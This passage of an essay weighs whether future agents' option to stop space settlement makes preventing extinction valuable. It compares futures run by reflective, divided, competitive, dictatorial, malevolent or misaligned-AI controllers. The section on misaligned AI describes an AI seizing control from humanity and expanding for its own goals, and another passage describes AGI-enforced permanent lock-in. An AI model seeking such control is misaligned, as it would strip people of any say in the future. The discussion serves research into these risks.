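Another commenter on the post argued that even a reflective civilisation under human control could be terrible. It might accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous benefits, endorse harsh retribution, or value free will more than preventing harm. Such agents would be neither indifferent nor mistaken by their own standards, and more reflection might only make them more confident. The commenter compared them to paperclip maximisers who debate at length whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether to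 make staples instead. Careful debate will not lead them to give up settlement to prevent suffering, because suffering is not among the things they are considering.

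## Futures compared by who controls them

Future agents may differ in their ability to make and carry out decisions together, as well as in how kind they are. A kind civilisation may be spread across too many stars to reach agreement, while a cruel ruler may be able to stop causing harm but not want to. Most of the futures discussed in this debate belong to one of six kinds: a reflective and coordinated civilisation, a well-meaning but divided one, one shaped by competition, a stable dictatorship, rule by malevolent agents, and control by misaligned AI. These kinds overlap, and one can turn into another.

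### A reflective, coordinated civilisation

The people of this future have studied ethics and the likely results of settlement for centuries. They want to do what is right even when it is expensive, and no group can start a settlement against the collective decision. Bostrom and MacAskill had something like this in mind when they argued for keeping humanity's options open.

Such people would probably settle space well, so letting them refuse would prevent little harm. Suppose that settlement has a 60% chance of being worth +100, as before, but the bad case is a loss of only 20 because they would treat their animals and digital workers decently. Committing them to settle is then worth 52. If they would refuse a bad settlement 90% of the time and a good one 5% of the time, leaving them the choice is worth 56.2. This gain of 4.2 units disappears if they would refuse more than 12% of good settlements.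 On a disvalue-focused view, even decent settlers might cause a loss of 120 in the bad case, and deferring to them would then gain about 40 units.

A ban on settlement also has to hold for as long as anyone is able to break it, because settlement needs to begin only once. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing in each century has about a 90% chance of surviving for a thousand years, a 37% chance of surviving for ten thousand, and almost no chance of surviving for a hundred thousand. Even wise people who correctly decide against settlement may therefore only postpone it unless they make the ban nearly permanent, which would take the choice away from descendants who might know still more.

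The authority that enforces a ban could also damage the reflection the ban is meant to allow. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical strong world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but lowers the value of the future by 5%, because it reduces moral diversity and makes authoritarian control permanent. If a future without this government is worth 100 when humanity survives and 0 when it doesn't, forming the government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95. MacAskill and Assadi use the example to show that lowering extinction risk can be a mistake. The example also applies to deferral, because such a government would be good at preventing settlement but probably poor at working out whether to prevent it.

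### A well-meaning but divided civilisation

Now suppose people are just as wise and kind but have no common authority, so any one party can begin settlement even if the others object.

Distance then makes agreement harder. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes DiGiovanni's guide to s-risks, which cites chapter 4 of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) on this point. No message travels faster than light, and the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so anyone on Earth who sent a question to a settlement there would wait about five million years for a reply.

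A launch is also difficult to reverse. Suppose that one group launches probes at 90% of the speed of light, and the others need ten years to persuade it that this was a mistake. If the group then sends a recall signal, the signal reaches the leading probes a century after launch, 90 light years from home. If the probes travel at 99% of the speed of light, the signal reaches them a thousand years after launch, 990 light years from home. By then the probes may have founded settlements around thousands of stars, and the signal would not persuade the people living there that the launch was a mistake.

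Force may not work either. MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker. An attacker would have to hit targets from light years away, while the defender could surround itself with protective dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to gain. If they are right, most settlements could come to regret the expansion and still be unable to stop the rest, though decent settlements would be safe from conquest.

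Division also makes it nearly certain that something will go badly wrong somewhere. If a thousand independent settlements each have a 1% chance of becoming a place of terrible suffering, the chance that at least one does is above 99.99%. A single civilisation of the same total size and with the same 1% risk would have a 99% chance of avoiding this. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but in the divided civilisation most settlers would want to end the suffering and be unable to.

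The option to stop is therefore very valuable before the first launch and has very little value afterwards. Option value in the wide sense lasts longer, because each settlement can still improve how it treats its own inhabitants. In principle, AI systems aboard every probe could enforce rules that all parties had agreed to before departure, but a civilisation that could reach such an agreement would already be fairly well coordinated.

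### A civilisation shaped by competition

If divided groups compete for long enough, competition may start to determine what they want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain this worry using the origins of altruism. In small tribes of relatives, helping others often helped a person's own genes to spread, but nobody could calculate exactly when, so people who simply enjoyed helping did well. Agents who plan better can cooperate exactly as far as it benefits them, so selection might eventually leave only a desire for power and descendants.

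Christiano thinks this misidentifies what selection rewards. An altruist who wants a galaxy of happy people and an egoist who wants a galaxy of his own copies both need to survive and gather resources first. If both can plan far ahead, they will behave much alike until it is time to spend those resources. Selection then favours patience over selfishness. For example, suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One spends 3% of its wealth each year and the other spends 1%, so their wealth grows by 2% and 4% a year. After 500 years, the more patient group is over 16,000 times richer.

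Patience would favour altruists if selfish people cared only about their own lifetimes. That has been roughly true so far, but a person who expects to live for a million years has selfish reasons to save. A dynasty or an AI that collects galaxies can also be patient. Christiano's argument shows that altruists need not lose, but it doesn't show that they will win.

According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Brian Tomasik accepts that the argument is valid and that altruism might not fall to zero, but doubts that people who plan for the very long term would outcompete corporations and governments with shorter horizons. Humane values have only mild control over the world today, so Tomasik would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. This is a reasonable starting point, although future institutions might pass on their goals more faithfully than present ones can.

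The researcher Carl Shulman makes a related argument about space. He compares "Eudaimonians", who want a universe full of rich and happy lives, with "Locusts", who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed and start creating those lives once there are no more stars to claim. Their probes would need to carry extra instructions, but these would add almost nothing to the load. If the instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall only a hundredth of a light year behind over ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can travel, which limits how far a slower probe can fall behind.

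Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, argues that values favouring expansion will tend to spread. People who value expansion for its own sake will, other things equal, claim more territory than people who worry about polluting space. This selection can happen within a civilisation, as its most expansionist members gain resources, or between civilisations. Buhler expects selection within a civilisation to matter far more, unless an early lock-in fixes values before selection can change them. Buhler quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted in 1998 that settlers at the frontier would come to value "whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge".

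The strength of the effect is much less clear. Buhler suggests that advanced AI could speed it up, and that people today may be unusually free to believe and value what they like. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* thought that selection was fairly weak within a civilisation and extremely weak between civilisations, because strong selection requires many different agents competing over a long period. To this commenter, the people competing to control AI seemed only somewhat more expansionist than average. Another commenter noted that if even mild expansionists can travel at almost the speed of light, fanatics can hardly go faster. Buhler is also uncertain how strong the effect is, and thinks it depends on which values are competing.

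For deferral, the most important competition is between people who have decided to settle space and people who want to think first. The second group gains little from Shulman's argument. If nobody else is expanding, waiting a thousand years loses only about 0.00003% of a region ten billion light years in radius. But if a rival ten light years away launches probes at nearly the speed of light, they will pass the undecided group's home within about a decade, and from then on the rival will reach almost every star first.

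The undecided group could send out its own probes to claim stars and leave them empty until it decides. This would keep the choice open, but the group would have to expand as fast as its rivals and then resist using what it had claimed. In the discussion of the essay, Buhler considers what happens if cautious expansionists join an ambitious project to make it safer. They slow the project down, so over time they tend to lose their place in it or change their minds.

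Technology could put cautious civilisations at a disadvantage in another way. One commenter imagined that the only route to the most advanced technology involved creating computer programs that suffer. Civilisations that refused to create them would fall behind those that didn't care about the suffering or accepted it in order to win. If there were many routes, a cautious civilisation could take a different one.

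Agents in a competitive future may know a great deal, since ignorance is a handicap, but those who would refuse to settle lose influence to those who wouldn't. Their r is therefore close to zero even if many of them have doubts. The main hope is that they end the competition before it changes them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that future generations might well coordinate to prevent heavy losses from selection, perhaps by forming a *singleton*, a single authority at the highest level. This would also keep individual parties from starting settlement on their own, but the outcome would then depend on what the authority wanted.

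### How an open future closes

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards. MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.)

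On this definition, a world can be locked in and still change. Suppose either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. Its government might change many times, but which country became dominant could still affect how good the future is likely to be. MacAskill uses the term *persistent path-dependence* for effects like this, which could easily have gone another way, last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and change the expected value of the future. Lock-in is a high degree of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp boundary.

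Almost nothing in history has been permanent, which seems to be evidence against the idea that anyone could control the future permanently. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have lost control because they died, because their successors had other values, or because an invention or an invasion surprised them. New technology could remove most of these causes.

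Forethought describes how a dominant power could use AGI to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The power would build an AGI that understood the constitution and aimed to enforce it, and would make every military and police robot obey that AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. As the working versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify the goals of the other's AI systems.

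A ruler doesn't need all this technology at the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for the next twenty, and then use those twenty to become secure for forty. MacAskill calls this process *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, even though the periods keep doubling in length. The government then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10% in every period, the government would still have a 12% chance of lasting twenty periods, which add up to more than ten million years.

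Space settlement could itself be a lock-in event, because whoever claims star systems first can keep them if they are easy to defend. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour the most powerful groups at the time, an auction would favour the richest, and a carefully designed allocation scheme could still contain a mistake. There may be little time to choose a rule. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy.

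Lock-in reduces the value of deferral because knowledge that arrives afterwards can't change the decision. MacAskill's 2014 example allowed 300 years for moral research. Suppose that in each century there is a 10% chance that the world commits itself to settling regardless of what anyone later discovers. Even if the research is certain to find the truth, the value of the option in the 60/40 example falls from 48 units to about 35. If the chance is 30% a century, the value falls to about 16.5. The effect of lock-in also depends on what is locked in. A civilisation could lock in a procedure for reflecting and changing its mind, which would keep the choice open for longer than an ordinary political system could.

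These authors' probabilities are judgements, not model results. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. Forethought cites a 2025 estimate from Metaculus, a site that combines people's forecasts, of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 on one definition. MacAskill thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

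That would leave two-thirds of the variance for later centuries and reduce the standard deviation by only about 18%. The remaining uncertainty supports deferral only if future agents can act on it, and they might be unable to predict or choose the outcome.

### A stable dictatorship

A global dictator can stop settlement more easily than any other kind of agent. The dictator has no rivals to coordinate with and no voters to persuade, so the result depends on what one person learns and wants. MacAskill and Assadi point out that such a society could range from about as good as possible to about as bad as possible.

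They add that a dictator, like anyone else, might learn what is good and not care, or might choose never to learn it. Staying ignorant would be particularly easy for a dictator. Forethought notes that moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate, and a dictator need never hear an opposing argument. A dictator could also lock resources into their original purpose, whatever anyone later came to believe.

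Suppose there is a 20% chance that the dictator reflects and then always makes the right decision about settlement, and that dictators who don't reflect always settle. In the 60/40 example, deferral then gains 9.6 units. If 30% of unreflective dictators instead refuse all settlement because they fear that distant colonies would rebel, the gain falls to 6.7 units, because they prevent more good settlements than bad ones. A dictator who could design perfectly loyal settlers would have less reason to fear rebellion.

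The deaths of rulers have usually limited this kind of gamble. If each new ruler has an independent 10% chance of being willing to reconsider settlement, the chance that at least one of twenty successive rulers will be is 88%. With a single ruler who never dies, the chance may stay at 10%. Forethought imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate his personality closely, and filling the government, the police and the army with copies.

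Forethought thinks a future dictator would more probably rule over beings designed to approve of the regime than over the secretly hostile population people often imagine. The regime would then need little surveillance, and outside observers could mistake the approval for evidence that all was well. People could also alter themselves, for example by making their loyalty to a party or a religion immune to argument. A dictator who did the same would never reconsider, even over an endless life.

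History suggests that people with power will try to make it last. Forethought cites the crusade Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. Such cases show how readily rulers suppress rival values, but they are weaker evidence about whether anyone could do so for millions of years.

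### Rule by malevolent agents

Some dictators would be worse than indifferent. Forethought argues that people who might seize global power are more likely than average to have "dark tetrad" traits (sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). MacAskill thinks such a ruler would be more likely than an average person to produce extremely bad outcomes, such as torturing enemies for entertainment, but doesn't estimate how much more likely.

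Malevolent people could be rare in the population but fairly common among dictators. If 2% of people were strongly malevolent and each was ten times as likely as anyone else to gain absolute power, they would make up about 17% of dictators. These figures are invented. The real ratio could be higher, since malevolent people may be more willing to fight for power, or lower, since others have reason to keep it from them.

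Malevolent rulers may understand the consequences of settlement very well, and they can refuse it, but they want some of the outcomes that would lead others to refuse. Learning which digital minds can suffer may not change what an indifferent ruler does, but a sadist can use that knowledge to cause more suffering, so better knowledge makes deferring to a sadist worse.

Deliberate harm could also be far more efficient than accidental harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that minds designed for intense experience might produce orders of magnitude more suffering from the same resources than minds designed for work. For a rough sense of the possible gain, consider that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and little of that experience is at its peak. If minds designed to suffer were a thousand times as efficient at producing suffering,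 a ruler who spent 0.1% of all resources on them would cause about as much suffering as the other 99.9% would if all of it caused suffering by accident.

However, a cruel person does not necessarily want more victims as their resources grow. A dictator who wants to punish personal enemies might be satisfied with a few thousand victims, which would be horrible but far less harmful than carelessly settling a galaxy. Cruelty would cause harm on the largest scale only if the person in control wanted as much suffering or domination as possible, or believed that vast numbers of beings deserved punishment.

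In the 60/40 example, deferral is worth −48 if future rulers settle only when settling is bad, compared with 12 for settling now. The loss is much greater if they also create suffering on purpose. Deciding now would avoid these losses only if later rulers obeyed the decision, and a ruler powerful enough to settle other galaxies could probably ignore an old treaty.

### Control by misaligned AI

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main example of a bad future agent is a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers didn't intend. Methods for aligning AI systems are still imperfect, so nobody can rule out a future controlled by such an AI.

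An AI able to take control from humanity would probably understand the world better than we do, and copies of it with the same goals might coordinate easily. It would therefore meet two of the requirements for deferral better than most human civilisations. It would fail the third, because it would have no reason to give up settlement for the sake of anything we value. More territory and energy would help with almost any goal, so an AI could want to expand even if it didn't value expansion in itself.

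In the 60/40 example, deferring to agents who settle regardless was worth 12. That figure is too high for an AI with unrelated goals, because it includes a 60% chance that settlement produces a great deal of good, which such an AI would have little reason to produce. Settlement would therefore be worth roughly zero if the AI's tools couldn't suffer, and less than zero if they could and fared badly.

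How bad this would be depends on how alignment fails. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* suggested that the values of misaligned AIs would be spread more evenly over all possible values than those of biological civilisations, but asked whether failures would mostly be near misses or big ones. A big miss might produce an AI that only wants paperclips, while a near miss might produce one that creates enormous numbers of minds but is slightly wrong about what makes their lives good. If 95% of misaligned AIs missed completely and each caused a loss of 5 units, while 5% missed narrowly and each caused a loss of 1,000, the near misses would account for about 91% of the expected loss.

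Humans could survive in a future without having any say in it. MacAskill and Assadi mention an AI that takes control but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as people have conserved giant pandas. Even if the survivors reflected for a million years and reached the right view about settlement, their view would not affect what happened.

Even if the AI killed everyone, the universe would probably not stay empty, because the AI could build its own civilisation. Forethought notes that the long-term case against AI takeover therefore depends on judging that this civilisation would be worse than one under human control, not merely that some civilisation is better than none. Someone who would prefer an empty universe to human settlement may still want to prevent AI takeover, since the alternative is settlement by agents who would never use the option to stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing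 the risk of extinction from misaligned AI probably looks positive even from the moral view most sceptical of preventing extinction.

DiGiovanni's guide to s-risks, quoted in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, concludes more narrowly that option value doesn't necessarily favour work on extinction risks from AI if preventing the worst outcomes of a takeover is easier than preventing the takeover itself. The two aims can therefore compete for the same money and researchers.

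Keeping control of AI at first may not be enough. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that an AI that improves itself may face a trade-off between learning and keeping its goals unchanged, especially if it competes with other AIs. A well-meaning civilisation could hand its decisions to AI systems that share its values, but centuries later those systems might have different values.

### The six futures side by side

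The table describes a typical case of each kind. "Harm at stake" means the harm that settlement could do if nobody stopped it.

| Who is in control | What they know | What they want | Can they stop? | Harm at stake | What deferral yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective, coordinated civilisation | A great deal about both facts and ethics | What is best on reflection | Yes, if their ban lasts | Fairly small on most views, larger on disvalue-focused ones | A reliable gain, but often a modest one |
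| Well-meaning but divided civilisation | As much, but perhaps too late | Mostly good things | Only before the first launch | Small in most settlements, severe in a few | A lot early on, very little later |
| Civilisation shaped by competition | A great deal about how to win | Increasingly, to expand | Only if rivals agree to end the race | Possibly large, mainly as a side effect | Little, unless the race ends early |
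| Stable dictatorship | Whatever the dictator is willing to learn | Whatever the dictator wants | Yes, easily | Anything from slight to extreme | A gamble on one person's character |
| Malevolent agents | Enough to make cruelty effective | Suffering or domination for some | Yes, but they have reason not to | Extreme, and partly deliberate | A loss compared with a lasting decision made now |
| Misaligned AI | Probably more than any human | Something unrelated to our values | Probably, but it has no reason to | Disputed, with near misses perhaps the worst | Nothing from the option to stop |

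## How much the option to stop is still worth

Critics of the option value argument still think the option to stop has some value. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor accepts that it makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Some risk of great harm would remain even after long reflection, and later discoveries could change what counts as a risk. The moral views people come to hold may also correlate with futures that are good by those views.

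### What Gloor concedes

The option to stop suits the risk that remains after long reflection, because the people facing that risk are able and willing to refuse. For example, a wise civilisation might still have to decide whether to run simulations of nature detailed enough to contain suffering animals. But futures with long reflection probably contain only a small part of the expected harm from settlement.

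The discoveries Gloor has in mind might come from infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in a universe with infinitely much good and bad, or from anthropics, which studies what we can infer from our own existence as observers. They could change which of two kinds of s-risk seems larger. A civilisation creates an s-risk *by action* if it spreads suffering itself, and *by omission* if it fails to relieve vast suffering that it didn't cause. Gloor thinks risks by action are probably larger, but grants that later generations may find otherwise. If they do, they will have reason to go into space rather than stay at home, so this possibility adds option value mainly in the wide sense.

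A numerical example shows how the quality of the future depends on people's views. Suppose a person is equally likely to end up, after reflection, with a disvalue-focused view or with what Gloor calls an *upside-focused* view, which places great weight on achieving very good futures. The future is worth 100 by upside-focused standards if most people come to hold the upside-focused view, and 20 if they don't. It is worth −10 by disvalue-focused standards if most people come to hold the disvalue-focused view, since they will take great care, and −50 if they don't.

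If other people's conclusions were unrelated to this person's, and equally likely to go either way, survival would be worth half of 60 minus half of 30, or 15. But arguments that persuade one careful thinker will probably persuade others. If there is an 80% chance that most people reach the same view as this person, survival is worth 33. If the chance is 30%, as it might be for someone with unusual intuitions, survival is worth 3.

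This gain doesn't require anyone to use the option to stop. It comes from correcting an estimate of the future's value that was too low, and it depends on the people in power having reflected at all, which is one of the things in doubt.

### If somebody else settles space

Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that human extinction might not leave the universe empty, which is the outcome pessimists have so far compared with survival. Another intelligent species could evolve on Earth and spread into space, and extraterrestrials could settle regions that humanity would otherwise have reached. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such settlers to be worse than humans by the preferences we would have after reflection, which they think are partly specific to humans.

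They give a formula for the effect (the letters here are different). Let V and D be the expected value and disvalue of settlement by humanity's descendants. If humanity dies out, others settle with probability t. The value and disvalue they produce add up to s times our total, and their ratio of value to disvalue is k times ours, with s and k between 0 and 1. Writing x for kV/D, the expected value of human extinction is

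t · s(V + D) · (x − 1)/(x + 1).

For a pessimist, D is larger than V, so x is below 1 and extinction has a negative value. For an optimist, that value can be negative or positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the difference with a pessimist called Ana and an optimist called Chris. In the table, t, s and k are all 0.5, and the values are invented.

| | V | D | Survival compared with an empty universe | Value of extinction if others may come | Survival compared with extinction |
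|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 72 | −32 | −15.8 | −16.2 |
| Chris | 60 | 48 | 12 | −6.2 | 18.2 |
| A stronger optimist | 90 | 10 | 80 | 15.9 | 64.1 |

Ana still thinks survival is worse than extinction, but by only half as much. Chris now favors survival more strongly, while the stronger optimist favors it less, because the other settlers would do some good.

Ana's figures come from the 60/40 example with the odds reversed. There, agents who refused 30% of bad settlements raised the value of survival only to −10.4, which is worse than an empty universe but better than −15.8. If others may come, even this weak option to stop makes survival the better outcome for Ana.

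Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude from a rough estimate that pessimists should revise their view of survival considerably upwards and optimists moderately downwards. The correction nearly disappears if the other settlers' values are so alien that they produce little we care about, since s is then close to zero. Several readers of a draft also expected their reflected preferences not to depend on anything specifically human. If they are right, there is less reason to expect humans to do better than anyone else. Humans might even do worse, for instance if they are bad at coordination and therefore unusually likely to build an AI they can't control. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that possibility, comparing humans with intelligent ants, but think it is too specific to deserve much weight.

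If civilisation collapses, its most likely successor may be another human civilisation. Gloor estimates a roughly 80–93% chance that a large catastrophe from biotechnology or nuclear war would only delay space settlement. On that estimate, preventing such a catastrophe preserves the choice in only 7–20% of cases. In the others, the survivors' descendants would eventually face the same choice. Gloor isn't confident, but thinks they would probably make a worse choice than people on the present course.

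### Relieving disvalue that already exists

Staying at home is also worse if the universe already contains suffering that future agents could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give some deliberately strange examples, such as people coming to care about fundamental physics, or finding that they live in a simulation and can affect what lies outside it. But they think most of the expected value lies in discoveries nobody has imagined yet. Concern for wild animals and for people in the far future is itself quite new.

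Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate in a footnote that survival would relieve about twice as much disvalue as it created. Their estimate assumes a disvalue-focused view, on which creating happy beings counts for nothing. Let R be the total resources that future agents spend on aims parallel or anti-parallel to our reflected preferences, and let e be the disvalue that one unit of resources can create or relieve. About 2.5% of R goes to anti-parallel aims, creating new disvalue equal to 2.5% of Re. The other 97.5% goes to parallel, altruistic aims. If there is a 20% chance that there is disvalue to relieve, and a quarter of the altruistic spending goes to relieving it, expected relief is 20% × 25% × 97.5% of Re, or about 4.9%.

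Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the inputs wild guesses. The advantage disappears if the chance of existing disvalue is 10% instead of 20%, if altruists spend 12% of their resources on relief instead of 25%, or if causing suffering is twice as easy as relieving it. They also describe the result as an upper bound, since there may not be enough disvalue within reach to use up a quarter of altruistic spending.

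More seriously, the estimate counts only the new disvalue that agents create on purpose. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that selfish spending would, on average, neither help nor harm whatever already exists. But selfish agents may also create new beings, such as digital workers, and some of these may suffer. If R is a tenth of all resources, the net relief equals the disvalue that agents could create by spending about 0.24% of all resources on cruelty. The advantage remains if deliberate cruelty produces a thousand times as much suffering per unit of resources as selfish spending does by accident, but if it produces only a hundred times as much, the accidental suffering is almost four times the relief.

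Gloor is more sceptical that space settlement would relieve distant suffering, because the observable universe looks empty and only a civilisation with compassionate values firmly in control would relieve such suffering if it found any. Gloor therefore thinks that people with disvalue-focused views have more to lose than to gain from space settlement.

The option to stop could greatly improve the balance. In the estimate, agents settle space whether or not there is anything to relieve. If they could find out first and settle only in the 20% of cases where there is something to relieve, the expected new disvalue from anti-parallel aims would fall from 2.5% of Re to 0.5%, while the relief would stay at 4.9%. This would require the altruists to stop everyone else from settling space in the other 80% of cases.

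### How the answer varies by moral view

The option to stop, the prospect of other settlers and the chance to relieve existing disvalue matter more to some people than to others. How much they matter depends mostly on how much weight a person gives to preventing bad things, how likely their views are to change on reflection, and how far those views differ from what most people would want on reflection.

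| Moral view | Option to stop | Other settlers | Relief of existing disvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, open to change, fairly common | Adds some value, mainly through moral discoveries | Strengthen or weaken the case for survival, depending on how good they would be | A bonus |
| Disvalue-focused, open to change, fairly common | Adds more, if future agents are wise and unselfish | Strengthen the case for survival | Might outweigh the harm from settlement |
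| Disvalue-focused, certain, fairly common | Adds only what factual discoveries bring | Strengthen the case for survival | Smaller, since no moral discovery can reveal it |
| Disvalue-focused, certain, unusual | Adds very little | Strengthen it, but less if humans share one's values no more than aliens would | Could be negative if future agents make things worse by one's own standards |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz find that the value of reducing extinction risk ranges from roughly neutral for someone in the last row to extremely high for someone in the first row who trusts future agents to reflect and act well. Even the roughly neutral estimate includes benefits unrelated to the option to stop, such as the greater cooperation that work on extinction risk often brings. People with unusual views might also ask whether to keep them if most reflective altruists want the opposite, and on some accounts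 of morality they should keep them.

How disvalue-focused a view is depends on how much weight it gives suffering relative to happiness. In a galaxy where 99% of people are extremely happy and 1% suffer extremely, every hundred lives are worth 99 − 10 = 89 if a life of extreme suffering counts ten times as much as a life of extreme happiness. At a hundred to one they are worth −1, and at a thousand to one they are worth −901. Gloor thinks a view is disvalue-focused in practice if the ratio is around a hundred, or perhaps a thousand, to one.

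People who accept ten to one or a thousand to one can already judge this galaxy. For people who accept a hundred to one, the verdict depends on whether the share of miserable lives is slightly above or below 1%. They have the most to gain from descendants who can predict that share accurately, provided those descendants weigh suffering as they do.

Even people who agree that suffering matters most disagree about whether to work for humanity's survival. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote the philosopher David Pearce, who argues that only humans or their successors could end cruelty in the rest of nature, and perhaps take responsibility for a much larger part of the universe. Brian Tomasik no longer supports work on extinction risks other than those from advanced AI. Gloor considers such work unpromising on disvalue-focused views, but thinks people who hold those views should not try to raise the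 risk of extinction. Most other people care a great deal about humanity's survival, and Gloor sees reducing extinction risk as part of a fair compromise with them.

### Why a small credence is not enough

One claim is that a 1% to 20% credence in an upside-focused view makes survival a top priority. This holds if wise agents are certain to be in charge, because they would build a very good future if that view is right and stay at home if it isn't.

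Now suppose wise agents gain control with probability g, and other agents settle regardless. On the upside-focused view, settlement is worth 100 if wise agents carry it out and 20 if others do. On the disvalue-focused view, wise agents stay home, which is worth 0, and the others cause a loss of 50. The table shows how much credence a person needs in the upside-focused view for survival to be better than an empty universe, assuming both views use the same unit.

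| Chance that wise agents are in control (g) | Credence needed in the upside-focused view |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 30% | 44% |

A 1% credence is enough only if g is above 98%, and a 20% credence is enough only if g is above 64%. So people who rely on a small credence are relying mostly on their confidence in future agents.

Even if survival is worth having, other work may be more valuable. Suppose that g is 50%, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and that a person gives each moral view 50% credence. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth about 0.18 units, while raising g by one percentage point is worth about 0.59, over three times as much. For someone certain of the upside-focused view, the figures are 0.60 and 0.72.

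This fits Gloor's suggestion that improving the quality of the future is at least as important for upside-focused views as ensuring that there is one, and is safer for people who are unsure. But the comparison assumes that the two percentage points are equally hard to achieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is probably easier to prevent a particular disaster this century than to influence the far future reliably in other ways. Gloor also accepts that option value becomes highly relevant once a person has a reasonably large credence in upside-focused views.

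### The option of ruin

Agents who keep their options open may also end up choosing an option worse than any available today. In the 60/40 example, waiting for an inquiry that is right 80% of the time is worth 38.4, against 12 for settling now. Suppose that waiting also adds some chance of losing control to agents who bring about an outcome worth −1,000. An added chance of just over 2.5% cancels the benefit of waiting. Only the added chance matters, because a civilisation that settled at once could also lose control.

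A long period of reflection might not be safe. The commenter who wrote of "option disvalue" in reply to the 2023 forum post doubted that humanity could arrange one at all. People would have to accept strict limits on what they did in the meantime, and malevolent agents could hijack the process. The commenter concluded that there is no substitute for reflecting now.

Deferral is also easiest to justify when people defer to their later selves. A doctor may advise a man of twenty-five to wait ten years before having a vasectomy. At thirty-five he will remember being twenty-five, share most of his younger self's aims and live with the result. He may have grown selfish or lost his ideals, but he will still represent his younger self much better than humanity as a whole would represent any one person alive today. With settlement, moreover, the people who decide may not be the ones who suffer if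 it goes badly.

### Can anyone tell whether deferral helps?

Every such calculation needs estimates of things nobody has observed, such as how often a civilisation would refuse to settle. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that besides being uncertain about known possibilities, we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, and intuition can't account for them precisely enough. DiGiovanni concludes that people who care impartially about everyone should suspend judgement about which strategies have better consequences overall. If this conclusion is right, it also applies to the strategy of keeping humanity alive so that our descendants can decide.

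Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Beliefs about how to improve the far future depend on judgement calls, meaning intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. Evolution never favoured people whose judgement calls about the far future were morally correct, so Buhler sees no reason to trust them. The option value argument, in Buhler's account, needs at least three assumptions of this kind:

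- Future decision-makers will be more confident than we are about whether humanity's survival is good.
- Their verdict will be correct.
- The good we do by preserving humanity, if they find survival good, is greater than the harm we do if they find it bad.

The assumption about good and harm is fairly easy to accept if the other two hold and future people can act on their verdict. If they correctly find survival harmful, they can stop, which limits the harm to the waiting period. The case that their verdict will be correct is much weaker.

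Suspending judgement differs from giving even odds. Buhler contrasts a fair coin with the question of whether a civilisation that replaced ours would do more for overall welfare than we would. Someone who bets on the coin can expect to win half the time. The replacement civilisation might be wiser because it was more advanced, or worse because selection had favoured values suited to expansion, and Buhler sees no sensible way to weigh these reasons against each other. If Buhler is right, nobody can say whether Ana and Chris should set k above or below 1.

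Any small advantage is enough to decide between two options of exactly equal value, but it may not be enough when we can say only that deferral is somewhere between 13.2 units worse and 33.6 units better than settling now. A guaranteed bonus of 5 units for deferring changes the range to between 8.2 units worse and 38.6 units better, and we still can't say which option is better.

In the comments on Buhler's essay, OscarD suggested that some work should help in most futures, such as making powerful people more altruistic or improving institutions. He added that well-informed people disagreed about who would win the 2024 US presidential election, but didn't all have to put the odds at 50%. Buhler replied that election forecasters have a record that others can check, and that people who judged politics well probably survived better. Nobody has such a record for effects that last until the end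 of time. OscarD thought the main disagreement was whether a rational person must have an exact probability for everything. Michael St Jules suggested that the way things seem to us might be enough to justify a belief, even without evidence that such impressions are reliable.

If Buhler is right, critics of deferral should also be somewhat less confident, because the claim that most expected disvalue lies in futures with indifferent or malevolent agents depends on judgement calls too. Being clueless about deferral gives nobody a reason to settle early or to welcome extinction.

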